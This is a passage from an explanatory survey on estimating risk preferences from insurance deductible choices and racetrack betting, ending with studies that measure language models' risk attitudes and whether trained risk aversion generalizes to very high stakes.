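The $200 deductible is one such choice. A household that doubles the weight on a claim will find all extra cover more attractive, but it still has no reason to buy $50 of cover and then refuse another $100 at the same price. Distorted odds therefore cannot explain why about 15% of households chose this deductible, though the other households may still have distorted the odds.

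A household that insures against both a likely loss and an unlikely one may also reveal whether it distorts the odds. If it overweights small chances, the amount it is willing to pay falls less steeply as the chance of a claim falls.

In *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, Barseghyan and Molinari (2023) use this difference to estimate how many households fit each explanation. In their model, some households follow expected utility with CARA, others are risk-neutral but distort the odds, and either type may overlook options. They study the same 7,736 households as the fitted model of attention, but look at the choice of collision deductible together with the choice of deductible for "comprehensive" cover, which pays for theft, fire and similar damage.

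Almost no household chose a comprehensive deductible higher than its collision deductible. This would be a strange coincidence if people considered the two policies separately, so the model treats each pair of deductibles as one option, with its own chance of being in the consideration set. The table compares the results with those from two models in which households see more of the menu. The dollar figures are the average amount that each type would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $500:

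| What households consider | Share with expected utility | Expected-utility type | Distorting type | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 20% | $245 | $93 | $123 |
| All pairs except those with a higher comprehensive deductible | 30% | $206 | $88 | $123 |
| Only some pairs, with estimated probabilities | 46% | $161 | $108 | $132 |

Allowing for overlooked options more than doubles the share of households that fit expected utility, and makes those households look much less risk-averse. But more than half of households still distort the odds, and they do so more strongly than in the model that assumes everyone sees every option. On this evidence, limited attention and distorted odds both help explain households' choices, and a researcher who leaves out one will get the other wrong.

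The exact shares are less certain. Barseghyan and Molinari assume that everyone considers the cheapest pair and that attention is unrelated to a household's type or its degree of risk aversion, which again rules out the hard case. They report the same main conclusions with other formulas for utility and distortion. But the dollar comparisons would change with a different gamble, because one type responds nonlinearly to the size of a loss and the other to its probability.

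They also estimate how much households lose by overlooking options. If every household saw every pair and chose by its own preferences, the average gain would be about $30, or 12.7% of the average price of the cheapest pair. If the distortions are mistakes that should not count toward a household's welfare, the gain is about $18. Researchers cannot tell from purchase records whether the distortions are mistakes, but asking households how likely they think a claim is would help.

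The most useful evidence about attention would be a record of which deductibles the insurance agent quoted or the customer opened on a website. An insurer could also show a random half of its new customers the full list and require them to compare every option before buying. The comparison must be required because customers can ignore options on a list they are shown. If distorted odds fully explain customers' choices, comparing every option should make little difference. If overlooked options matter, sales of the $200 deductible should collapse, and choices among the others should change too.

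## Betting markets: love of risk or mistaken odds

Even a researcher who knows every option a household considered may be unable to separate its beliefs from its attitude to risk. A household that would pay at most $1,000 for full cover against a 5% chance of losing $10,000 may be risk-averse, or it may be risk-neutral and give the loss a weight of 10%. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that the household's maximum price for a second policy, with a different deductible, can separate risk aversion from the extra weight.

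The prices do not show where the weight comes from. One household may wrongly believe that the chance of a loss is 10%, while another knows that it is 5% but gives it double weight. If every option has only two possible outcomes, the two households will always choose alike. The difference still matters, because seeing the claims records might change the mistaken household's mind, while the other household already knows the correct chance.

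Options with three outcomes can help distinguish mistaken odds from deliberate weighting. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of losing $10,000 and a 5% chance of losing $5,000, but never loses both. If it mistakenly doubles each chance and is otherwise risk-neutral, it will pay $500 to get rid of the smaller loss. Under rank-dependent utility, the leading theory of deliberate weighting, the weight on an outcome depends on how bad it is compared with the others. A household that treats a 5% chance of the worst outcome as 10%, and a 10% chance of losing anything as 16%, has only 6% left for the smaller loss, so it will pay $300 to get rid of it.

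In their appendix, Barseghyan and colleagues show that one version of Kőszegi and Rabin's loss aversion has exactly the same effect as a change in these weights, however many outcomes a lottery has. No set of choices, even from a rich menu, could therefore separate the two.

### Odds at the racetrack

Horse races let researchers compare the price of a chance with how often it comes off. In pari-mutuel betting, the usual system at American tracks, the track takes a cut of all the money bet on a race and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. If a horse attracts a share s of the money and the track's cut is τ, a winning $1 bet makes a profit of

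R = (1 − τ)/s − 1

R is the horse's odds. With a cut of 20%, a horse that attracts 40% of the money has odds of 1/1, and a horse that attracts 1% has odds of 79/1. The odds therefore show how bettors divided their money, and the results of many races show how often horses at given odds win.

Griffith compared the two in 1949, using 1,386 American races, and found that bettors put too little money on favorites and too much on longshots. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias. Snowberg and Wolfers measured it in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010), using records of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. A bettor would have lost 5.5 cents per dollar by backing the favorite in every race, 23 cents by betting at random, and about 61 cents by betting on horses at 100/1 or longer.

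This is odd because longshots are riskier and worse value. A risk-averse person who knew the true chances would never choose one over a favorite. Bettors must therefore like risk, misjudge or overweight the chances, or get something besides money from backing a longshot.

### One set of odds, two explanations

In 1965, Martin Weitzman used more than 12,000 New York races to estimate the utility function of a "Mr. Avmart", short for the average man at the race track. Weitzman assumed that Mr. Avmart knew how often horses at each price won. Since people back horses at every price, Mr. Avmart had to be indifferent between them. If losing has a utility of zero, this means that

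p(R) × u(R) = C

where p(R) is the chance that a horse at odds R wins and C is the same for every horse. When one horse wins half as often as another, its prize must be worth twice as much to him. The resulting utility curve got steeper as winnings rose from $5 to $500, so Weitzman concluded that Mr. Avmart loved risk.

Griffith had assumed the opposite, that bettors care only about average winnings. If so, we can infer their beliefs from the odds they accept. A risk-neutral person who takes odds of 9/1 must think the horse has at least a 10% chance of winning, whatever its true chance is.

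The table applies both approaches to the returns that Snowberg and Wolfers report, which are −18% for odds between 4/1 and 9/1 and −61% for the longest odds. It sets the utility of losing $1 at zero and the utility of not betting at one. (Snowberg and Wolfers also adjust for the track's cut, which the table leaves out.)

| Odds | True chance of winning | Utility of winning, if bettors know the odds | Utility of winning for a risk-neutral bettor | Believed chance, if bettors are risk-neutral |
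|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/1 | 16.4% | 6.1 | 5 | 20% |
| 9/1 | 8.2% | 12.2 | 10 | 10% |
| 100/1 | 0.39% | 259 | 101 | 0.99% |

Either bettors value a $100 win more than two and a half times as much as a risk-neutral person would, or they think a horse with a 0.39% chance has a chance of about 1%. Both explanations fit every row exactly, and would still do so however many races were added. A researcher who has only the odds and results of ordinary bets can't choose between them without assuming something about the shape of utility or of beliefs.

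Mukhtar Ali used both methods in a 1977 study of 20,247 harness races. Assuming that bettors' beliefs were correct, Ali estimated a coefficient of relative risk aversion of −0.18, which is mildly risk-loving. But Ali also proved that the bias could arise among risk-neutral bettors who disagree but are right on average.

Suppose a race has two horses and the favorite's true chance is 75%. Bettors' opinions of that chance are spread evenly between 55% and 95%, each person bets $1, and the track takes no cut. If 75% of the money were on the favorite, only half the bettors would think it worth backing at those odds. The shares settle when 68% of the money is on the favorite, because 68% of bettors think its chance is above 68%. On average, backing the favorite then earns 11% and backing the other horse loses 22%. This gap arises even though no bettor loves risk and the typical bettor estimates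 the favorite's chance correctly.

### Weighting wins and losses in British races

Weitzman's method treats all horses at 10/1 as having the same chance, whatever else is in the race. Jullien and Salanié (2000), in *Estimating Preferences under Risk*, removed this problem in a study of 34,443 British races. They assumed that the average bettor was indifferent between all the horses in each race. Since the horses' chances must also add up to one, any proposed utility function implies a definite chance for each horse:

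pᵢ = [1/(u(Rᵢ) − u(−1))] divided by the sum of the same term over all horses in the race

They then looked for the utility function that made the actual winners most likely. With CARA utility, r multiplied by the stake was −0.055, so the average bettor was again risk-loving. Someone with this coefficient would accept odds of 10/1 on a horse with a 6.8% chance of winning. That bet loses 25 pence per pound on average, the same as British bettors lost at those odds.

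The data don't include how much people bet, so the estimate can't be turned into an r per pound. If the usual stake was £5, r was −0.011, and if it was £50, r was −0.0011.

Jullien and Salanié next allowed the bettor to give the chance of winning a weight different from its probability. In most versions this hardly improved the fit over expected utility. Only cumulative prospect theory, which allows separate weights for gains and losses, fit clearly better. They explain in a later survey, *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors* (Jullien and Salanié, 2005), that the average bettor seemed to give the chance of losing too much weight. The excess was greatest when that chance was about 20% and shrank as losing became more certain. It therefore reduced the appeal of favorites more than that of longshots, so favorites had to offer better value to attract bets.

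A bettor like this does not necessarily love risk. The survey also points out that the same estimates describe a risk-neutral person who has more fun backing longshots, and that the data cannot separate the two explanations. A thrill that grows with the odds would affect the estimates, but a constant thrill from having money on a race would not, because it makes every horse equally more attractive.

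In Britain, the bias could also come from bookmakers, who set the odds. A bookmaker who fears that some customers have inside information may protect himself by offering poor odds on longshots, which could produce the bias whatever ordinary bettors think. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because Snowberg and Wolfers found about the same bias in the United States, where the odds depend on how much bettors stake on each outcome.

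### Bets on two horses at once

Love of risk and mistaken odds explain ordinary bets equally well, so Snowberg and Wolfers used more complicated bets to tell them apart. One is the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. The two explanations imply different prices for exactas.

Suppose that horse A is at 4/1 and horse B at 9/1. A risk-neutral bettor who takes these odds at face value thinks that A has a 20% chance of winning and B a 10% chance. If A wins, B has to beat the remaining horses to come second. A common formula puts B's chance of doing so at its chance of winning divided by the chance that A loses:

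0.10/(1 − 0.20) = 12.5%

The bettor multiplies 20% by 12.5% and gets 2.5%, or 1 in 40, so the exacta should have odds of 39/1.

A risk-loving bettor who knows the true chances is especially attracted to long odds and will accept worse value to get them. The exacta should therefore pay less than 39/1. The table works this out with a CARA utility function that Snowberg and Wolfers found to fit ordinary bets reasonably well, in which r is −0.017 per unit staked:

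| Exacta | Odds if bettors love risk | Odds if bettors misjudge chances | Average odds in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/1 horse first, 9/1 horse second | 33/1 | 39/1 | 39/1 |
| 9/1 horse first, 4/1 horse second | 36/1 | 44/1 | 44/1 |

Few pairs of horses fit this well. Across all the races with usable data, Snowberg and Wolfers compared predicted prices with actual ones for exactas, for quinellas (the first two horses in either order) and for trifectas (the first three in order). They used a flexible utility curve instead of CARA:

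| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, love of risk | Average error, mistaken odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34% | 28% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39% | 36% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57% |

The mistaken-odds explanation did better in each comparison, though its advantage for quinellas was small and all the errors were large. Neither explanation did well at very long odds. Mistaken odds still did better when Snowberg and Wolfers estimated the chance of coming second directly from race results, so the formula for second place does not explain the advantage.

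They also used the prices of the winning exacta and quinella to predict which of the first two horses had won. The predictions based on mistaken odds correlated positively with the results, and those based on love of risk correlated negatively. Under the love-of-risk model, risk-lovers overprice long-odds exactas, which are therefore unlikely to win. The records give a price only for the winning exacta, so the model tends to underestimate the probability of the order that occurred.

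All these tests depend on an assumption about how bettors combine chances. Snowberg and Wolfers assume that people misjudge A's chance of winning, separately misjudge B's chance of coming second, and multiply the two misjudged chances. A bettor might instead work out the true chance of the whole exacta and misjudge that once. The predicted odds would then be 33/1, the same as for a risk-loving bettor. The tests therefore reject both love of risk and every theory in which people distort the overall chance of winning, and support only the theory in which people distort each step. Laboratory experiments suggest that people tend to treat a compound gamble as a series of steps, so the assumption is reasonable, but the racing data can't confirm it independently.

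The tests also do not show that bettors are mistaken. Snowberg and Wolfers call the distortions misperceptions, but acknowledge that they could equally be a preference for certain kinds of gamble. The tests can distinguish a curved utility function from distorted weights but, as in the insurance example, cannot identify why the weights are distorted.

### Bettors who disagree

Weitzman, Jullien and Salanié, and Snowberg and Wolfers all describe a single average bettor. At the track, the people who back a longshot are usually a small minority, and the preferences attributed to this average bettor may not describe them or anyone else.

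Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2015), in *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, develop Ali's idea that disagreement causes the bias. They assume everyone is risk-neutral and opinions scatter around the truth. A little disagreement can distort the odds a lot when the true chance is tiny. Suppose a horse has a 0.9% chance of winning and 99 out of 100 bettors know this. The other bettor thinks the chance is above 1% and is the only one to back the horse. If everyone bets $1, the horse draws 1% of the pool, and a bet on it loses 10% on average even if the track takes nothing.

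A 2012 version of the paper uses 176,000 North American races from 2003 to 2006 to estimate how much bettors disagree. For each possible spread of opinions, the researchers work out which chances of winning would have led bettors to divide their money as they did. They then choose the spread that makes the actual winners most likely. In the best fit, about 70% of bettors had nearly correct beliefs, and the rest had widely scattered ones. Extreme longshots returned 35 cents per dollar, compared with 76 cents for an average bet, but only 5% of bettors had to prefer them to an average bet to produce those odds.

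Gandhi and Serrano-Padial compared this model of disagreement with one in which everyone knows the odds but some people like risk more than others. The second model fitted worse and required almost 99% of bettors to be risk-loving. Cumulative prospect theory fitted better than the second model, but a formal test still rejected it and did not reject the model of disagreement.

Gandhi and Serrano-Padial's most persuasive evidence comes from maiden races, which are for horses that have never won. Bettors have less information in these races, so their opinions should differ more, but their attitudes to risk should be the same as in other races on the same day at the same track. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial found a much stronger bias in maiden races. They estimated that the share of well-informed bettors was about the same in both kinds of race, but that opinions were more scattered in maiden races.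 Fixed preferences alone don't obviously explain the stronger bias. The main alternative explanation is that some people like or dislike betting when the odds are unclear, which is a matter of taste but could also vary with the information available.

In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) shows that if risk-neutral traders start with different beliefs and can invest only limited sums, prices react too little to new information, which can produce a favorite-longshot bias. According to *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017), when traders are risk-averse, a price equals their mean belief only if they all share a logarithmic utility function (CRRA with a coefficient of one). Researchers therefore need to know traders' attitude to risk before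 they can infer beliefs from prices.

### Bettors with different tastes

Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, assume instead that everyone knows the true odds and that people differ in how they respond to them. (Amit Gandhi is an author of both papers.) The method ranks bettors from those who most prefer favorites to those who most prefer longshots. If the favorite has 40% of the money and the second favorite 30%, the bettor at the 40th percentile must be indifferent between those two horses, and the bettor at the 70th percentile between the second and third favorites. In another race, the same bettors face different odds. With enough races, the researcher can learn how people at each percentile trade a better chance against a bigger prize, without seeing individual bets.

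Chiappori and colleagues measure this tradeoff by the percentage increase in payout that makes up for a 1% fall in the chance of winning. For a risk-neutral person, this figure is 1%. Someone who needs a larger increase prefers favorites, while someone who needs a smaller one will accept a lower expected return on a longshot. Under expected utility, the figure can depend on the size of the payout but not on the chance of winning, which lets the researchers test the theory.

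Chiappori and colleagues found that expected utility fitted data from more than 25,000 American races poorly, even when preferences could vary between bettors. They prefer models in which everyone has the same preferences and the fit comes mostly from distorted weights on the odds. Letting people differ improved the fit only slightly. Under their preferred estimates, the same person may be risk-averse for some bets and risk-loving for others, which CARA and CRRA rule out. Charpin also found that distorted weights explained bets better than expected utility did, using data from a French betting operator for 2013 to 2015.

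The method requires people to differ along a single dimension. It allows bettors who like risk more to also distort the odds more, but it doesn't allow the two traits to vary independently. The estimates violated the ranking of bettors for about half the sample, so one dimension is probably too few.

The two papers do not really test each other's explanations. Each paper's main model lets only one thing vary, so Gandhi and Serrano-Padial attribute any unexplained demand for longshots to beliefs, and Chiappori and colleagues attribute it to preferences. Neither paper finds that love of risk, in the sense of a utility curve that gets steeper, explains the bias well. The results from maiden races favor disagreement over fixed weights, but a model with both might do better than either.

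### Who bets, and how much

Race records contain nothing about people who stayed at home. Jullien and Salanié argue that bettors are probably among the most risk-loving people in the population, and that people who travel to the track may differ even from those who bet elsewhere. They suggest treating estimates from the track as an upper limit on the risk that an average person would accept. That is sensible if people go to the races because they love risk, but if they go for the horses or the company, the estimates may not be an upper limit.

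Gandhi and Serrano-Padial likewise model which horse people bet on but not whether they bet, because they have no data on people who don't bet. Chiappori and colleagues extend their theory to cover the decision to bet on a race, but leave that decision out of their estimates.

Odds also depend on the amount of money bet rather than the number of bettors, so someone who bets $1,000 moves them as much as 200 people who bet $5 each. An estimate of the "average bettor" is therefore weighted toward the people who bet the most, but most of these studies assume that everyone bets the same amount.

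Records of individual accounts would solve some of these problems, because they show how much each person bets and let the researcher follow one person through many bets. Chiappori and colleagues cite Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2016), who use individual gambling data to estimate risk preferences. Jullien and Salanié mention Steven Levitt's study of biases and skill among people betting on American football.

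But an account still doesn't contain the bettor's beliefs. A CARA bettor who thinks that a horse at odds R has a chance p of winning would ideally bet

b = ln(Rp/(1 − p))/((R + 1)r)

At odds of 1/1 this is the same formula that applied to *Card Sharks*. Suppose someone bets $50 at 9/1. The r that explains the stake depends heavily on what the person thinks of the horse:

| Believed chance of winning | r per dollar |
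|---|---|
| 11% | 0.0002 |
| 12% | 0.0004 |
| 15% | 0.0009 |

Even a risk-neutral bettor would have no reason to bet on a horse they thought had exactly a 10% chance of winning. A bettor who thinks the chance is 9% must be risk-loving or betting for fun. More bets by the same person don't automatically help, because the bettor forms a new belief about each horse.

With a long betting account, a researcher can at least check whether the bettor's beliefs could be right on average. For longshots, this takes many bets. After 900 bets on horses that win about 10% of the time, the margin of error on the win rate is still about plus or minus two percentage points, which is wide enough to include every row of the table except the last. The win rate also doesn't show what the bettor believed. An overconfident bettor may win 9% of the time and sincerely believe that the rate should be 12%.

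### Asking people what they believe

The direct solution is to ask people what they think the chance is. If a household acts as though a 5% chance were 10%, and says the chance is 10%, it is probably mistaken. If it says 5%, it may know the chance but give it extra weight. A survey can therefore separate two explanations that choices between two-outcome lotteries cannot. Charles Manski has long argued for asking people for probabilities instead of assuming that their expectations are correct.

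However, small errors in the chances people state lead to large errors in r. For the household that would pay at most $1,000 for full cover, a stated chance of 5% implies an r of 0.000137, 8% implies 0.000047, and 10% implies zero. People often round to multiples of five or ten, and some say "50%" when they have no idea. Rounding matters much less for a coin flip than for a house fire. At the track, a bettor who can't say whether a horse's chance is 0.4% or 1% can't tell the researcher which column of the earlier table is right.

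Researchers can pay people for accuracy, but the payment may bring risk aversion back into the answer. Under a standard scheme, a person who reports a chance q receives

S × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the event happens, and S × (1 − q²) if it doesn't

where S is the largest possible payment. A risk-neutral person earns most on average by reporting the truth. A risk-averse person does better by moving the answer toward 50%, which makes the two payments more equal. With CARA utility and a true belief p, the best report satisfies

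q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(rS(1 − 2q))

If S is $100 and r is 0.01, someone who believes the chance is 5% will report about 10%. That value of r is close to the 95th percentile in Cohen and Einav's estimates for Israeli drivers. The researcher would then wrongly attribute the person's caution to a mistaken belief rather than to risk aversion. A smaller payment reduces the distortion, but also the incentive to think. Paying with tickets for a fixed prize removes the distortion if people maximize expected utility, because the value of the tickets is then proportional to the chance of winning. But people who distort probabilities may also distort their chances in that lottery.

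Timing matters as well. Someone who has just bought a policy or backed a horse has a reason to defend the decision, so the question should come before the choice. Asking beforehand may prompt people to think about odds they would otherwise have ignored, and change what they choose. A researcher could measure this effect by questioning only a random half of the bettors and comparing their bets with everyone else's. (AI models' statements of confidence raise similar doubts.)

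The researcher could ask bettors at a racetrack to estimate every horse's chance of winning a race, and check that each bettor's answers add up to 100%. The results of enough races would show whether those estimates were right. If people who back 100/1 horses say that such horses win about 1% of the time, when the true figure is closer to 0.4%, mistaken odds could explain most of the bias. If they give the right figure and back the horses anyway, the cause must be love of risk, deliberate weighting or the fun of a long shot, and the researcher would need bets with several possible prizes to begin to separate those.

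## Is there one stable risk preference to find?

An r estimated from a household's car insurance is of little use for predicting its other decisions if the household has a different r for its home and another for its pension. Economists have checked for this by studying several decisions by the same people, and AI researchers have started to give the same model several kinds of test.

### One household, several policies

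In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) studied 702 households that had each chosen three deductibles on car and home insurance. Each choice implies a range for r, and the three ranges should overlap if a household has one stable r. They overlapped for 23% of households, compared with the 14% expected if households had picked their deductibles at random. If every household either had one stable r or chose at random, these figures imply that about one in ten was stable. Many households seemed more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

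The test assumes that households follow expected utility and weight their claim risks correctly. A household that breaks those assumptions can look inconsistent when it isn't. Suppose a household has a 10% chance of a collision claim and a 2% chance of a theft claim. It refuses to pay $90 to cut its collision deductible from $1,000 to $500, but pays $35 for the same cut in its theft deductible. Under CARA, the refusal means r is at most 0.0009 and the purchase means r is at least 0.0017, so no single r fits both choices. But suppose the household is risk-neutral and treats a 10% chance as 16% and a 2% chance as 8%, as the 2013 study of three deductibles estimated. It then values the collision cut at $80, less than the $90 price, and the theft cut at $40, more than the $35 price, so it refuses the first and buys the second.

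Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, turned the problem around. They assumed that each household has the same preferences for all three policies and asked which preferences would explain its choices. They used the 4,170 households from the 2013 study, but left out 541 whose choices no version of their model could explain. A household can fit more than one row of the table:

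| Type of household | Share whose three choices fit |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse, with correct odds | Two in five |
| Risk-neutral, with any weights that rise with the true chance | Four in five |
| Any distortion that adds the same amount to every chance | Three in five |
| Loss aversion or disappointment aversion | Two in five |

Explaining the choices of nearly half the households required assuming that they distorted the odds, while fewer than one in 20 households required a curved utility function. Many households that looked unstable in the 2011 test might therefore have stable preferences that expected utility describes badly.

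This evidence for stability is weaker than it looks, because weights that can take almost any rising shape will fit many sets of three choices. Barseghyan and colleagues checked for this and found that the flexible weights still did substantially better than correct odds after allowing for how easily each model fits. But a single set of weights for everyone explained all three choices of only about one household in five. If each household has a stable risk preference, those preferences differ between households, and a researcher needs several choices from each household to estimate them.

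### Rankings and amounts

A less demanding test is whether people who take more risk than their peers in one setting also do so in another. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues applied this test to just under 13,000 employees of the aluminum company Alcoa in *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012). Alcoa introduced new benefits in 2004, so many of the choices that year were new. The researchers ranked the options in each of five kinds of insurance, and the investments in the company's 401(k) retirement plan, by how much risk each left with the employee.

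Employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one setting tended to do so in the others. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as a detailed set of personal characteristics did. Retirement investments predicted insurance choices much less well, though the link was stronger among older, better-paid and more financially sophisticated employees.

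Einav and colleagues also asked how many employees could have a single r in all six settings. They let the general level of risk aversion differ between settings, as long as it shifted in the same way for everyone. Just over 30% of employees made choices that fitted this model.

That allowance is large. Suppose three employees have an r of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003 when they choose dental cover, and 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 when they choose disability cover. Their ranking is the same for both, but anyone who used the dental figures to price disability cover would be using values of r that are ten times too low. A company needs only the ranking to decide which of two AI models is more cautious, but it needs the value of r to predict how much an agent will pay to avoid a loss.

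Even the ranking of people by risk aversion can change with the stakes. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' choices of three property deductibles with their choices of limits on two kinds of liability cover, which pays when the customer harms someone else. The ranking of households was stable across settings with similar stakes, but not across settings with very different ones. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. In the classroom versions of *Deal or No Deal*, the estimated r fell as the prizes grew. The liability results are a bigger problem for prediction, because a single correction for the size of the stakes cannot account for a change in ranking.

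Hypothetical questions may not give the right amount of risk aversion either. In 1983, Charles Wolf and Larry Pohlman compared a bond dealer's answers to hypothetical gambles with the dealer's decisions at work, and found four times as much risk aversion at work. For small risks, the payment a person needs for bearing a risk is proportional to r, so a prediction from the hypothetical answers would have been only a quarter of what the dealer required at work. The study covered only one dealer, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

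A single coefficient may also combine traits that should be kept separate. In economics, prudence is a preference for facing an unavoidable gamble when one is richer rather than poorer. Under CARA, r determines both a person's prudence and their risk aversion. Experiments with adolescents by Sebastian Schneider and Matthias Sutter suggest that prudence is related to behavior outside the laboratory, and that ignoring it gives a misleading picture of the effects of risk aversion.

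The evidence on people supports something between one universal r and no stable preference. Einav and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to test for complete stability by itself, since any such test also depends on the model used to interpret the choices. This is a fair point, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to use r from one setting to predict choices in another, because that prediction depends on the model too.

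### Reading a preference from a model's scores

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve language models by giving them pairs of investments and asking for a one-word choice. For seven open-weight models, they read the scores behind the answer directly. For the other five, they asked each question repeatedly and estimated the same quantities from the answers. They assumed that an investment is worth

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

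where μ is its average return in percent and σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely returns vary. A risk-neutral model has a β of zero. The gap between the scores for two investments should then be κ times the gap in V, where κ measures how strongly the model responds to the figures in front of it.

All twelve values of β were positive, ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0114. For an investor whose whole wealth is in the portfolio, these correspond to CRRA coefficients of roughly 0.6 to 2.3, which is ordinary for people. The models also always ranked an investment with a higher return and lower risk above its rival, and they rarely ranked A above B, B above C and C above A.

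The order of the options affected the models' choices. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and averaged the results to remove this effect. When one investment had a higher return and lower risk, the seven open-weight models never picked the same position both times. They did so for 14% of pairs when a higher return came with higher risk, and for 42% when the two investments were about equally attractive. Position therefore interferes most with close decisions, which are the most informative about risk aversion. Deployment logs normally record each menu in only one order, so they don't allow the same averaging.

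Adding a third investment that was worse than both others also shifted models' preferences between the original two. Gemma-4-31B's average score corresponds to the useless option multiplying or dividing the odds of choosing one original investment over the other by about 15. For Llama-3.1-8B, the equivalent change was only about 17%. Most of these shifts changed the strength of a preference without reversing it, but they can change the decision when a model is nearly indifferent. An agent's search results often include flights or suppliers that nobody would choose, and these might affect its decisions in the same way.

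Buchanan and Foster also tried two other wordings of the same question, one laid out compactly like a table and one in more neutral language. The table below applies their estimates to a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35%. A model should favor the safer investment if its β is above 0.0049. The percentages leave out the effect of position:

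| Model | Wording | β | Chance of taking the riskier investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 0.0091 | 45% |
| | Compact | 0.0002 | 53% |
| | Neutral | 0.0058 | 49% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Original | 0.0114 | 31% |
| | Compact | 0.0043 | 52% |
| | Neutral | 0.0043 | 52% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Original | 0.0045 | 68% |
| | Compact | 0.0044 | 65% |
| | Neutral | 0.0050 | 45% |

Llama's β falls about sixtyfold when the layout changes, but its behavior hardly changes because it responds so weakly to return and risk that its choices are close to random throughout. Gemma's β rises by only 12% between the original and neutral wordings, but its chance of taking the riskier investment drops by 23 percentage points, because Gemma responds strongly to small differences in value and this pair of investments is near its point of indifference. β can therefore change a lot when behavior barely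 does, or the reverse, so a researcher should compare predicted choices as well as values of β.

When four of the open-weight models explained their reasoning before answering, β fell in two and rose in two, while the effect of position grew in all four. These models are small, so the result may not hold for the systems that companies now use as agents.

Training can give a model a chosen risk preference. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B toward a β of 0.0045 and then measured 0.0046 on investments it had not seen. After training, the order of the options no longer had much effect, but the useless third option had a larger one, equivalent to changing the odds by about 50%, up from about 17%. This is good evidence that a model can learn a particular risk preference over one kind of gamble and that the researchers' method can recover it, but the strength of the preference still depended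 on which other options were offered. They did not test whether the trained preference carried over to decisions very different from choosing between two portfolios.

### Lotteries, surveys and advice

To compare different kinds of test, Fish and colleagues gave 54 models lottery questions, personality-style surveys and dilemmas that real people had written, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Another model judged how risky the advice on each dilemma was. The researchers then kept the 29 models that could do the necessary arithmetic and answered consistently enough for their scores to be meaningful. This was reasonable, but it also removed the models least likely to have a stable preference.

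Among the 29 remaining models, a 30-question survey about activities such as skydiving explained about 28% of the variation in whether models preferred risky or cautious advice. For people, the same survey explained less than 2%. The survey also predicted how risky the models' own advice was, and five newer models roughly followed the same pattern. The models' lottery answers predicted neither the advice they gave nor the advice they preferred.

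Models' survey scores were only modestly related to their advice. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of recommending the riskier course. The least and most adventurous models were only 1.3 points apart, which corresponds to a difference of six or seven percentage points. The 29 models also came from a handful of companies, and models from the same company often resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 29 unrelated models would.

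Small lotteries failed partly because the models treated them as arithmetic problems. The questions offered a chance of $10 against sure amounts in whole dollars, and 14 of the 29 models scored exactly as a chooser maximizing average winnings would. That does not prove they are indifferent to risk. A CARA chooser with an r of 0.001 values a coin flip for $10 at $4.99, which a list of whole-dollar amounts cannot distinguish from $5, but values a coin flip for $1,000 at only $380. A single r could therefore explain part of what looks like a change of attitude between small and large gambles.

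The models did differ in risk aversion when the lotteries were larger. Fish and colleagues used prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been risk-neutral when the stakes were $10, valued these gambles at an average of 39% below their expected value. (GPT-5.6 also counted as risk-neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' game, which used 20 tokens.) But models that were cautious about large lotteries did not give more cautious advice. If anything, their advice was slightly less cautious.

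Claude Opus 5, for example, was among the more adventurous models on the survey but among the most cautious about large lotteries, where it took a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million. Fish and colleagues suggest that the survey may measure openness to new experiences, while the lotteries measure caution about money. That is plausible for questions about whitewater rafting, but the mismatch between surveys and lotteries remained when they used only the survey's financial questions. The form of the question probably matters too, because survey questions are about general attitudes, while lotteries come with exact odds, which encourage calculation.

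The difference between choosing for oneself and advising others doesn't fully explain why the lotteries failed to predict the models' advice. The researchers also presented the lotteries as requests for advice from a user who had been offered two ways to receive money. The survey asked models what they would do themselves, yet it predicted their advice. Surveys also predicted which advice people preferred, while lotteries played for real money did not.

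*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* reaches a more encouraging conclusion. Six models and 100 people completed three open-ended tasks, including deciding how urgently patients needed treatment and how to invest in an uncertain market. Participants judged the risk before making each decision, so the researchers could compare how cautiously they acted at the same perceived level of risk. This partly separates beliefs from preferences, provided the decision was based on the stated judgment.

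One of the two studies may be measuring stability across similar tasks, and the other across dissimilar ones. The three open-ended tasks differ in subject but share the same steps, while a lottery and a career dilemma have little in common. The Alcoa employees were likewise more consistent across kinds of insurance than between insurance and retirement investments.

### From low stakes to very high ones

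Forethought's proposal to make AI systems risk-averse works only if caution learned on small gambles survives when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and then offering it imaginary ones with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. (Elliott Thornley, one of the proposal's two authors, worked on the study.)

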